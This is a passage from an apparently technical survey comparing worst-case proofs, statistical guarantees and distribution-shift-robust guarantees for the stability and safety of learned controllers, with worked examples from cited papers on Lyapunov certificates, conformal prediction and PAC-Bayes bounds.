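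Bound propagation is faster but less precise. A program starts with limits on the state and works out limits on each layer's output in turn. Suppose the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) and V = |x|, so that for positive states V falls by x − 0.5·x. For states between 1 and 4, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, so this method finds only that the decrease is at least −1, which doesn't prove that V falls. The true decrease is always at least 0.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two occurrences of x as if they could have different values. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency problem and rearrange their formulas to reduce it.

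The general remedy is branch and bound, which splits any range where the lower bound on the decrease is not positive. Between 2.5 and 4, the decrease is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which proves the claim for that half. Between 1 and 2.5, the bound is still negative (1 − 1.25 = −0.25), so the program splits that range again. The bounds for 1 to 1.75 and 1.75 to 2.5 are 0.125 and 0.5, so the claim holds on all three ranges and therefore for every state from 1 to 4.

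A piece that touches zero never passes, however small, because its bound is minus half its width. Verifiers therefore usually skip a small neighbourhood of the target. Hyperlyve skips states within 10⁻⁶ of it, and Yarbrough and colleagues give a figure of about 10⁻² for one competing tool. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that with such a gap they can show at most that the loop gets close to the target, not that it converges.

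The verifier is also software and can be wrong. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that an earlier program had skipped parts of the region when it checked a six-dimensional model of an aircraft. The corrected program could not complete the proof. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, reduce this risk with Lean, a proof assistant in which a small, heavily scrutinised program checks every step. A language model proposes a certificate, solvers try to verify it, and Lean handles the conditions they cannot settle. In one example, four solvers failed on a condition that contained a cosine and covered an unbounded plane: two could not handle cosines, one needed a bounded region, and one ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including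 22 that solvers alone would have left unresolved. However, its controllers and certificates are short formulas, so the result does not carry over to neural networks.

### How large a system can be

In 2024, Yang and colleagues verified neural certificates in up to eight dimensions, while earlier ones had reached four at most. The earlier methods required V to fall throughout a chosen box, including corners from which the loop might never recover. Yang and colleagues required V to fall only where it is below a threshold, and required the next state to stay in the box. They trained the controller with a fast search for violations and ran the slow verifier, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, only at the end. Verification took 1.1 hours for a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. It took 8.9 hours when the drone had to infer its state from six lidar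 rays. That problem had eight dimensions because the errors in the inferred state count too.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Hyperlyve* certified a two-link robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller in 53 minutes, while two competing tools reached the one-hour time limit and a third failed with an error. It also certified a ten-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds, but that model has no neural controller. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a neural controller for a ten-variable drone in under ten minutes and verified a region in which nearby trajectories converge. Their condition does not require trajectories to stay inside that region, so it is weaker than a proof that the drone returns to its target.

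| Work | System | State dimensions | Neural controller | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Planar drone with lidar | 8 | yes | Return to the target from a verified set |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-link robot arm | 4 | yes | Return to the target across a chosen box |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic on a network | 10 | no | Return to the target across a chosen box |
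| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone | 10 | yes | Runs draw together while in a region |

Training a controller is easier than proving anything about it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a working controller for a twelve-dimensional drone, although its verifier already had difficulty with six-dimensional systems. The main obstacle is the number of boxes into which the state space must be split. If a proof needs ten slices along each axis, two dimensions make 100 boxes, six make a million and twelve make a trillion. Better bounds reduce the number of slices, but Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a Lyapunov function built from max(0, z) units is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means a violation is quick to confirm once found, but every known method of proving there is none can take time that grows exponentially with the size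 of the problem.

A camera supplies thousands of numbers per image, so these methods are far from covering a vehicle that steers by camera. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that they ever will. They argue that engineers can at least aim for conventional safety-critical software that might contain no faults, whereas failures in learned components are so easy to find that a perfect one seems unlikely. This is a serious objection to verifying perception, but it has less force against a loop with only eight state dimensions, for which Yang and colleagues have a proof.

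### The argument that learned systems are at best statistically stable

Even a proof in a thousand dimensions would have to start from a description of the process. Ledesma Martin and Pauli assume that the designer knows the equations of motion, as does most work on neural certificates. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) concerns the stability of a planar drone, but it replaces the equations with a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. A successful verification would prove a result about that network, and someone would have to bound the difference between the network and a real drone's motion before applying the result to the drone.

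This leads to an argument that learned systems cannot have worst-case guarantees. Stability requires the estimation error to lie in some set, such as |a − â| < 1. A finite data set can establish this only with confidence 1 − δ, because any sample may be unrepresentative. That confidence applies only to the conditions that produced the sample, so a learned loop is at best statistically stable while those conditions last.

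Fiedler and colleagues provide a clear case. Part of their system is an unknown curve φ, which they estimate from noisy measurements by Gaussian process regression, a method that returns a best guess μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for each input. They then compute a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|φ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x.

From this band they derive two straight lines through the origin that enclose φ, and design a controller that works for every curve between those lines. They prove that the controller stabilises the true system with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same confidence level as in the learning step, because the design step adds no uncertainty.

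They tested the method on a simulated distillation column. Prior knowledge placed φ between lines with slopes of −0.9 and 0.9, and the resulting controller had a performance level of 10.56, a worst-case measure of tracking error and control effort in which lower is better. With 50 measurements and δ = 0.001, the slopes narrowed to −0.25 and 0.55 and the level improved to 3.16. Learning thus improved the performance level by more than a factor of three, but it replaced a deterministic guarantee, which is certain if the prior knowledge is right, with a statistical one that holds with 99.9% confidence.

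The example also shows that the argument is overstated for changing conditions. The band holds for every x, including inputs that were rare in the data, where it is wider. A covariate shift therefore does not break the guarantee. However, the guarantee requires an assumption about how wild φ can be, expressed as a limit on a mathematical norm. Fiedler and colleagues set that limit at twice the true value, which they could do because they had chosen φ themselves. An engineer with a real column would have to justify the limit another way. If φ itself changes, which is called a concept shift, the old band may no longer contain it, and the engineer could not tell this from δ or the norm.

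Finite data can sometimes give bounds that hold with certainty. Suppose x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and physics keeps the disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1. One step from x = 1 then determines a to within 0.1, with certainty. Fiedler and colleagues note that similar methods exist for unknown curves when the noise has a hard limit. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so some statistical doubt remains. Designers can also use conformal prediction to calculate r from past errors, but that bound is statistical, and using it inside a controller can undermine it because the controller's actions change later errors.

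### Limiting what the learned part can do

There is a more important exception, in which stability does not depend on the estimate at all. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + g,

where g is the output of a learned component and a simple piece of code limits its size to 0.3·|x(t)|. Then |x(t+1)| is at most 0.8·|x(t)|, whatever g is. The deviation shrinks by at least a fifth at each step and is below 11% of its starting value after ten. The designer could train g on the wrong data, or let an opponent choose it, and the loop would still be stable. With V = |x|, this is a deterministic guarantee for a loop that contains a learned part. The "at best statistical" claim therefore holds only where stability depends on the estimate being accurate.

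The best reply available to defenders of worst-case proof is to let the learned component improve performance but never give it enough influence to cause instability. The limit can also reduce performance. If the ideal correction is −0.5·x, which would bring the state to the target in one step, the limit allows only −0.3·x and leaves a fifth of the deviation. The guarantee also depends on the rest of the loop being as the designer described it. If the factor of 0.5 rises to 0.75, a badly chosen g can make the deviation grow by 5% per step. The code sets the limit on g from the measured state, so if a faulty sensor doubles x, the limit becomes 0.6·|x| and the deviation can grow by 10% per step. When the sensor is a camera with a neural network behind it, the proof again depends on a learned estimate.

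Clipping also requires a loop that is stable without the learned part. If the deviation grows by half at each step, a correction of at most 0.3·|x| cannot stop it, and one large enough to stop it could also do harm. Engineers then use a fallback controller. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the standard arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the process most of the time, and a simple, verified one takes over before the state leaves the set from which it can recover.

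Suppose that x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u(t) and the motor can push with a force of at most 1. At full force, the fallback controller reduces the deviation whenever 1.5·|x| − 1 < |x|, which means |x| must be below 2. The designer sets the boundary at 1.9 to leave some margin. At each step, a runtime monitor predicts the next state under the learned controller's proposed action. If the predicted state is within the boundary, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. From 1.9, full force leads to 1.85, so the state never crosses the boundary however bad the learned controller is, and the fallback controller can bring it back to the target at any time.

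Simpler monitors reduce performance more. A monitor that measures only the current state, and not the proposed action, must allow for the learned controller pushing outwards with full force. It must then switch whenever |x| exceeds 0.6, because 1.5·0.6 + 1 is already 1.9. This leaves the learned controller less than a third of the range.

The fallback arrangement also depends on the model of the process. If the growth factor rises from 1.5 to 1.7, the fallback controller can recover only from deviations below about 1.43. A deviation of 1.8 is still inside the old boundary, but it now grows to 2.06 even under full force, and the state diverges while the verified controller is in charge. A designer who had planned for factors up to 1.7 would have set the boundary at 1.4 and kept the guarantee, but with a smaller operating range. Choosing r in robust control involves the same trade-off. A fallback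 architecture doesn't need an accurate learned controller, but it still needs a bound on everything else.

The fallback must also leave the system in a safe state. Stopping is usually acceptable for a single car, but during the San Francisco blackout, stalled Waymo taxis obstructed first responders. A proof about one car's motion would not have covered that harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from controllers to AI in general. Developers would supply three things with a system: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model may contain probabilities and the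 proof may establish a limit on the chance of harm, so the proposal is not strictly worst-case. Like robust control, it requires proof before deployment instead of inference from tests.

It also depends on a model, and a much larger one. For a drone, the world model is a few equations and an error bound. For a system that gives medical advice or designs molecules, it would have to include human bodies and perhaps human behaviour. Andrew Dickson makes this his main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that formal proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack such rules for the situations that matter. Even with the rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof about the real world.

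Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to have only enough scope and detail for the specification at hand, and it can represent its own uncertainty. This is a good answer for a warehouse robot, which can still do useful work under a generous error bound. It is much weaker for the systems that worry Dickson. A credible error bound on a model of human biology may allow so many outcomes that no useful action satisfies the specification, just as no controller satisfies Lyapunov's inequality when r is large enough.

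## The case for statistical guarantees

An engineer can measure how a vehicle's motors and brakes respond and set limits on them, but nobody can write an error bound for everything that might happen on a city street, because there is no list of possible streets and no known worst one. For this reason, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, call an explicit uncertainty model of a robot's environment unrealistic. They also doubt the usual workarounds. Programming emergency manoeuvres that always succeed can make the robot extremely cautious, and the assumption that obstacles are far apart is rarely true of real places.

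A statistical guarantee is made by collecting examples of the environment, measuring how often the system fails, and reporting a failure rate with a stated confidence. Its defenders consider this more honest than a proof based on a guessed assumption. The scalar controller was stable for every estimation error no larger than 0.8, but when the error has a standard deviation of 0.4, it exceeds 0.8 for 4.6% of data sets. The deterministic guarantee doesn't include that percentage, which is what someone deciding whether to use the controller most needs to know.

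### A bound made from past errors

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form of conformal prediction. Take a program that predicts where a delivery robot will come to rest after it brakes. Engineers set aside 99 stops as calibration data, each from a separate run and none used in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that works as follows in this case:

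1. For each of the 99 stops, calculate the error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual stopping points.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a miss rate α, here 10%, and take the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up and n is the number of errors. Here k = 100·0.9 = 90. Say the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres.
4. For the next stop, claim that the robot will come to rest within 0.4 metres of the predicted point.

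The claim is right with a probability of 90% if the new error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable and no two are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it is within the bound exactly when it is among the 90 smallest.

This argument does not depend on how the program works or how its errors are distributed. A bad program still gets a valid bound, but a wide one. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the result's usefulness depends mainly on how engineers score the errors. If the program also estimates its own uncertainty u, they can divide each error by u before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.6, the bound becomes 1.6·u. That is 0.16 metres on a dry floor where u is 0.1, and 0.8 metres on a wet floor where u is 0.5. For a program that labels images, the same method produces a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the right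 label 90% of the time.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over stops. A team that happens to record 99 easy stops gets a bound that is too small and keeps using it until it recalibrates. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the true coverage, the share of future errors that fall within a particular team's bound. Here it follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. With 1,000 calibration errors, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

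A team that wants more certainty can use a wider bound, such as the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. Coverage is then at least 90% for more than 97% of calibration sets. This is a statistical guarantee of the form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, where "error" means the probability that a new case falls outside the bound.

Stability concerns a whole run, not just one prediction. If each of 50 steps had an independent 10% chance of an error above the bound, only about 0.5% of runs would stay within the bound throughout. Engineers can instead score each run by its largest error. The 90th smallest of 99 such scores then bounds the error at every step of a new run with 90% probability, but only up to the length of the recorded runs.

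### Testing a controller on sampled environments

Conformal prediction applies to a program that is already finished. A designer who uses the same data to choose a controller and to certify it can underestimate how often it fails. Suppose 50 candidate controllers each collide in 10% of environments, and the designer tests them all in 100 sampled environments. If their failures are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one collides four times or fewer. The designer picks that one and believes its collision rate is 4% or less.

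Majumdar and colleagues correct for this with a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Each data point is a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles. The controller's actions can therefore affect its later inputs within an environment while the data points remain independent. A run costs 1 if the robot collides within a fixed time and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any environments, the designer gives each candidate controller a probability, and these probabilities form a distribution P₀. Training replaces it with a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its controller at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the N sampled environments,

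C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

C(P) is the collision rate in new environments and Ĉ(P) is the rate in the sampled ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from P₀. It is zero if the designer ignores the data, and ln 50, or about 3.9, if the designer starts with 50 equally likely controllers and settles on one. With N = 100 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.195 in the first case and 0.240 in the second. Using the data to choose one controller therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the bound, on top of the 19.5 due to the small sample. With 10,000 environments, the square root falls to 0.022 in the first case and 0.026 in the second.

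Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders and steers using 20 distance readings. The vehicle had 50 candidate steering rules. They calculated the guarantees with a tighter version of the bound, at 99% confidence, and estimated the true success rates from 100,000 further environments.

| Sampled environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
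|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A hundred times more data barely improved the driving but raised the guarantee by 8.2 points, almost to the true rate.

The guarantee covers only a five-second run. At a 91.3% success rate, a vehicle that met a new field of obstacles every five seconds would go a full minute without a collision about a third of the time.

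The method can handle controllers far too complex for worst-case verifiers, which struggle with more than about ten state variables. Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network to choose a robot arm's grasp from a depth image. With 2,000 training objects, they could guarantee a success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects from the same source, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 such objects in simulation. A network trained without the correction term that makes the guarantee possible succeeded on 78.0%, so the term also seems to have improved the controller here.

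The hardware evidence is thinner. A small drone's controller, trained in 1,000 simulated environments, had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The drone also had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system supplied simulated readings. Strictly, the guarantee covers only the simulator's distribution of environments, and the netted flight area was not drawn from it. Bensalem and colleagues make a similar point about simulation in general, that an image can be "photo-realistic" without being real.

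### Functions that fall on average

If a designer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise, Lyapunov's method can give a guarantee with no time limit. Persistent noise keeps the state from settling exactly on the target, so the designer chooses a region around the target and requires V to fall on average only outside that region. V is then called a supermartingale certificate, after the term for a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If V is never negative and falls by at least ε on average at each step outside the region, the loop reaches the region with probability one, in at most V(x(0))/ε steps on average. This bound holds because the total expected fall cannot exceed V's starting value.

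*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural controller and a neural V together. A verifier lays a grid over the states and bounds the expected next value of V at each grid point. V must fall by enough to cover the states between grid points, and any point that fails this test goes back into the training data. The method was tested in simulation on a linear system with limited control force and on an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright. Each system had two state variables. Training and verification took 61 and 44 minutes. The computation needed for checking grows exponentially with the number of state variables but only linearly with the size of the controller. The target regions were generous, containing about 97% and 98% of the allowed states.

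Ansaripour and colleagues claim that, with probability one, the loop eventually stays inside the target region for good, although noise can push it out again after it first arrives. Their theorem requires V to fall on average wherever it is at least some level c, and to be at least c + J + d outside the target region, where J is the most that V can rise in one step and d is a safety margin. When V climbs above c, it is at first no higher than c + J. By Kushner's inequality, the chance that it then reaches c + J + d before dropping back to c is at most (c + J)/(c + J + d), or two thirds if all three numbers are 1. They conclude that the chance of leaving the region N times is at most this fraction to the power N, which tends to zero as N grows.

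This conclusion does not follow, because the two thirds applies to each climb above c and the loop can make infinitely many climbs. Consider a position x that moves up by 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise moves down by 1, never going below zero. V = x falls by 0.5 on average wherever x is at least 1. With c = J = d = 1, the target region can be every position below 3, and all the conditions of the theorem hold. But four upward steps in a row, which have a 1 in 256 chance, take the position to 4 or beyond from anywhere in the region, so this keeps happening in an endless run. The certificate does show that the loop always returns to the region.

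Ansaripour and colleagues mention an older certificate that closes this gap by also requiring that V not rise on average inside the region. They could not use it because their verifier checks a slightly stricter inequality than the one it has to prove. Under that stricter inequality, V would have to fall on average at every state, which is impossible where V is at its minimum.

A sound supermartingale certificate can still fail if it assumes the wrong noise distribution, which the designer may have to estimate from data. In the loop that halves or triples its state, V = x² falls on average only if the chance of tripling is below about 0.086. If the true chance is 0.10, a designer who records 100 steps has a 32% chance of seeing eight triplings or fewer. Using that observed frequency as the true chance, the designer would certify a loop whose mean square grows.

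### Averages and individual cases

Conformal and PAC-Bayes guarantees apply to the average over cases, so they can hold even when the system always fails for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A method whose bound always holds for the first group and never for the second has 90% coverage. Similarly, a guaranteed success rate of 82.2% could hold even if the vehicle collided every time in one type of obstacle field that made up 17.8% of the total.

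A user would prefer 90% coverage for each input. Angelopoulos and Bates report that this is impossible when nothing is known about the distribution. Inputs such as temperatures or images hardly ever repeat exactly, so the data usually contain no earlier outcome for a given input, and its outcome could be unlike those at all neighbouring inputs. To guarantee 90% coverage at that input, whatever the true relation, a method would have to include each possible outcome in its bound at least 90% of the time. A bound that wide, such as "the robot will stop somewhere", is useless. Fiedler and colleagues obtained a band that covers every input, but they had to assume a limit on how irregular the unknown curve could be.

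Engineers who want to avoid such assumptions can settle for coverage by group. For instance, they can sort the calibration stops by whether the floor was wet or dry and calculate a separate bound for each group. The ranking argument then works within each group, so coverage is 90% on wet floors and 90% on dry ones.

A separate bound for each group takes more data. A 90% bound needs at least nine errors from the group, because with eight the formula would use the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist. A 99% bound needs at least 99, and showing that a failure is very rare takes many more. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as wet or dry and day or night, define 1,024 groups, so the engineers would need about 100,000 stops to have 99 in each. They would also have to think of the groups that matter, as with the National Academies' scenarios. Coverage within a group is still an average, so a 90% bound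 for wet floors may hold much less than 90% of the time on a wet floor with an oil patch.

Bensalem and colleagues propose to find the groups automatically. Their software would record a neural network's past decisions, cluster similar ones into boxes, and mark each box as good or bad according to whether those decisions were correct. It would then calculate an error bound for each box from the samples inside it. During operation, a runtime monitor would accept decisions that fall in good boxes and reject those in bad ones. They admit that a monitor that rejected every decision would make the network safe but useless. They leave to future work the step that combines the bounds into one guarantee for the whole component.

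Group bounds give some protection when the environment changes. If wet floors go from 10% of stops to 50%, a robot with a separate bound for each type of floor keeps its 90% coverage, as long as stops on each type are like those in the calibration data. With a single bound that always held on dry floors and never on wet ones, coverage would fall from 90% to 50%. But worn brakes change the stops on both types of floor, so the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Coverage could drop to 80% or to 20%, and there is no way to tell which from the calibration data. Some methods widen the bound in advance to allow for a limited change.

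## The case for guarantees over a bounded shift

The delivery robot's engineers can't tell from calibration data how much worn brakes will reduce its coverage, but they can decide in advance how much change the guarantee should allow for. They choose a shift radius, the largest allowed distance between the old and new distributions, and certify the system for every distribution within that radius. The guarantee then still holds after a moderate change in the environment.

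Guarantees over a bounded shift combine worst-case proof with statistics. An adversary may choose the new distribution from a stated set, as in robust control, but individual cases are then drawn from it at random. Engineers therefore promise a failure rate rather than no failures at all. The usefulness of that promise depends heavily on how they measure the distance between distributions.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

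The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the share of foggy images rises from 2% to 6%, and the distribution within each group, foggy and clear, stays the same, the distance is 0.04.

The simplest guarantee follows almost immediately. Let A be the event that the system fails, and suppose engineers have shown that its probability under the old distribution P is at most α. If the new distribution Q is within total variation ρ of P, the probability of A can rise by at most ρ, so

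Q(A) ≤ P(A) + ρ ≤ α + ρ.

A 1% failure bound becomes 6% when the shift has a distance ρ of 0.05. This holds for any system and any kind of shift within that distance, including covariate shift and concept shift. Tightening the bound requires more information, because a shift that turns 5% of all cases from successes into failures has a distance of exactly 0.05 and raises a 1% failure rate to 6%.

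Total variation distance measures absolute changes in probability, so an event that goes from 50% to 51% counts about the same as one that goes from nearly 0% to 1%. It also does not account for how far outcomes move. If a robot always stopped after exactly 2 metres and now always stops after 2.001, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the change hardly matters.

Other measures use the density ratio, which is how many times likelier each outcome has become. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use a family of these measures called f-divergences. To calculate one, they apply a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the density ratio z and average the result over the old distribution. Choosing f(z) = ½·|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z·ln z gives the Kullback–Leibler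 divergence. The latter is measured in nats and appeared in the PAC-Bayes bound as a measure of how far training had moved the choice of controller.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence charges more for a large ratio. If it is at most r, the worst possible failure rate q is the solution above α of

q·ln(q/α) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − α)) = r.

For α = 0.01 and r = 0.05, q is about 5.5%. The divergence is infinite if something that never happened under the old distribution becomes possible, so it cannot describe the arrival of a new kind of obstacle, but total variation can.

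Engineers can also limit the density ratio directly. If no event becomes more than five times as likely, a 1% failure rate can rise to at most 5%. The three limits give similar answers for a 1% bound but very different ones for a rare failure.

| Limit on the shift | A 1% bound becomes | A one-in-a-million bound becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.05 | 6% | about 5% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05 nats | about 5.5% | about 0.64% |
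| No event more than five times likelier | 5% | five in a million |

Even a shift of 0.01 in total variation raises a one-in-a-million bound on the probability of failure to just over 1%, a ten-thousandfold increase. A one-in-a-billion bound would also rise to about 1%, so the work of making failures that rare adds almost nothing to the guarantee. Only a limit on the density ratio preserves a claim about very rare failures. But to justify such a limit, engineers must already know that the rare failures haven't become much more common.

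The camera on the foggy coast shows how loose these bounds can be. Fog went from 2% of images to 30%, which is a total variation of 0.28, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.58 nats and a largest density ratio of 15. Under these three limits, the old error rate of 0.2% could rise to as much as 28%, 16% and 3% respectively, but it actually rose to 1.6%. The bounds are higher because the adversary may make the misread images more common, whereas the real shift made all foggy images more common, including the 95% that the camera reads correctly.

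Wasserstein distance measures how far outcomes move. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot that now stops a millimetre later, it is one millimetre. The measure requires a sensible notion of distance between cases, which exists for stopping points but not for camera images compared pixel by pixel.

If a loss changes by at most L per unit change in the disturbance, a shift within Wasserstein radius ρ raises the average loss by at most L·ρ. The radius doesn't directly limit the chance of crossing a threshold, because many stops could lie just short of the threshold and a tiny shift could push them all over it. Adding a margin to the threshold solves this. If errors move by 0.01 metres on average, at most 5% of the probability can move by more than 0.2 metres, since 0.01/0.2 is 0.05. So if the robot missed its 0.4-metre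 bound 10% of the time before the shift, it will miss a 0.6-metre bound at most 15% of the time afterwards.

### Conformal bounds that survive a shift

The α + ρ argument also applies to the robot's 99 calibration stops. Without a shift, the 90th smallest error gave a bound with 90% coverage. To keep 90% coverage after a shift of up to 0.05 in total variation, the engineers need a bound that misses at most 5% of stops under the old distribution, so they take the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.5 metres, the new bound is 10 centimetres larger than the old one. Statisticians call this method robust conformal prediction.

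At a radius of 0.09, the engineers must use the largest error they have. At 0.10, they would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the method gives no finite bound. More data would not help, because a shift that large could consist entirely of new stops that overshoot whatever bound they chose. Robust conformal prediction with total variation can give a finite bound only when the radius is smaller than the miss rate the user will accept.

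Engineers who know more about the shift can do better. In 2019, Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift. It weights each old error by the density ratio of its input, which is how many times as likely that input is after the shift as before. Suppose that 10 of the 99 stops were on wet floors, and that wet floors go from 10% of stops to 50%. A wet stop is now 5 times as likely and a dry stop about 0.56 times as likely, so one wet stop counts as much as nine dry ones. The engineers choose the smallest bound that contains errors carrying at least 90% of the total weight. They include the new stop's own weight in the total and, to be safe, treat its error as infinite.

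If the ten wet stops had the ten largest errors, the ordinary bound equals the smallest of those errors, so the other nine exceed it. The weighted bound equals the second largest, so only one exceeds it. The weighted bound keeps 90% coverage on the new mix without any allowance for an adversary. This shift has a total variation of 0.4, far beyond what the robust method could handle.

The weighted method needs the density ratio of every input, which is just two numbers if the inputs are two kinds of floor. For camera images, engineers would have to know how much more likely each possible image has become. They can estimate this by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy. The method also fails if an input in the new environment was impossible in the old one, because its ratio is infinite. It doesn't protect against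 worn brakes, because they change the errors on a given floor. Uneven weights also make the data less informative. By a standard rule of thumb, the 99 weighted stops provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

### What an assumed radius costs

Hashemi and colleagues apply robust conformal prediction to whole trajectories. They use a simulator, which may differ from the real system, to train a neural network that predicts a trajectory from its starting state. A verifier then computes a tube that contains everything the network can predict from the allowed starting states. They widen this tube by a conformal bound on the network's errors, scoring each trajectory by its largest scaled error. The guarantee limits the probability that a real trajectory leaves the widened tube within a fixed time. The method requires a simulator and a shift radius chosen beforehand, but not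 the simulator's equations.

They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables over five seconds, and on an unstable oscillator with two state variables over one second. The "real" systems were copies of the simulators with more noise, which put the shift slightly inside the chosen radius. The table's coverage figures are the shares of trajectories from these noisier copies whose errors stayed within the conformal bound.

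| System | Radius (total variation) | Promised coverage | Coverage with the allowance | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, coverage was 9 to 21 percentage points below the target. With it, coverage was 9 to 19 points above the target, because the allowance also prepares for shifts worse than the one that occurred. Hashemi and colleagues had to calibrate for 99.5% in the simulator to guarantee 77% for the oscillator. This requires a wider tube and raises the minimum number of calibration trajectories from about four to about 200.

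The quadcopter's final tube contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the allowance for a shift, because the verifier's enclosure was already conservative. The allowance corrected the error bound but made no measurable difference to whether the quadcopter stayed in the tube. The oscillator is better evidence for the allowance, because its tube contained 95.9% of trajectories with it and only 56.5% without it.

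The distance also depends on whether engineers measure it between complete trajectories or between error scores. When the oscillator's noise rose by 38%, an observer could recognise nearly every complete fifty-step trajectory as coming from the noisier system. The total variation between the two distributions of trajectories is therefore close to 1, and a bound of α + 1 is worthless. But the guarantee depends only on the distribution of the error scores, which Hashemi and colleagues estimated had moved by 0.21. Summarising each trajectory in one number can never increase the distance and often reduces it greatly.

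In a PAC-Bayes guarantee, the allowance can also influence the choice of controller. Majumdar and colleagues had extended their bound to shifts measured by f-divergences. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, point out that this extension adds the same constant for every controller. They use Wasserstein distance instead, and their bound has the form

average cost in operation ≤ average cost in the samples + ρ·L + a term for the limited number of samples.

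L is the controller's sensitivity, the most that a disturbance of unit size can add to its cost. Suppose one controller has an average cost of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 5, and another has an average cost of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 2. With no shift, the first is better. With a shift radius of 0.1, and leaving out the sampling term, the bound is 1.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second, so training would favour the second.

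Herceg and Antunes assume that the process is linear and known exactly, and that the disturbances are either Gaussian with a known covariance or bounded in size. Their guarantee therefore covers a change in the disturbances, such as stronger wind, but not a change in the process itself, such as a heavier load, which they leave to future work. The guarantee bounds the average cost over a fixed number of steps but does not limit the probability of a failure.

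The method was tested on a simulated object that a controller pushes along a line for ten steps. The shift moved the mean of the disturbances and was chosen to stay within a radius of 0.08. That radius is large, because a typical sequence of disturbances in the original data had a total size of about 0.09. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every sample size tested, while the robust bound held. The robust controller also had a lower cost than the ordinary one, but both faced the shifted disturbances, so the comparison does not show how much performance the robust controller's caution gives up when there is no shift.

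### Making the radius smaller

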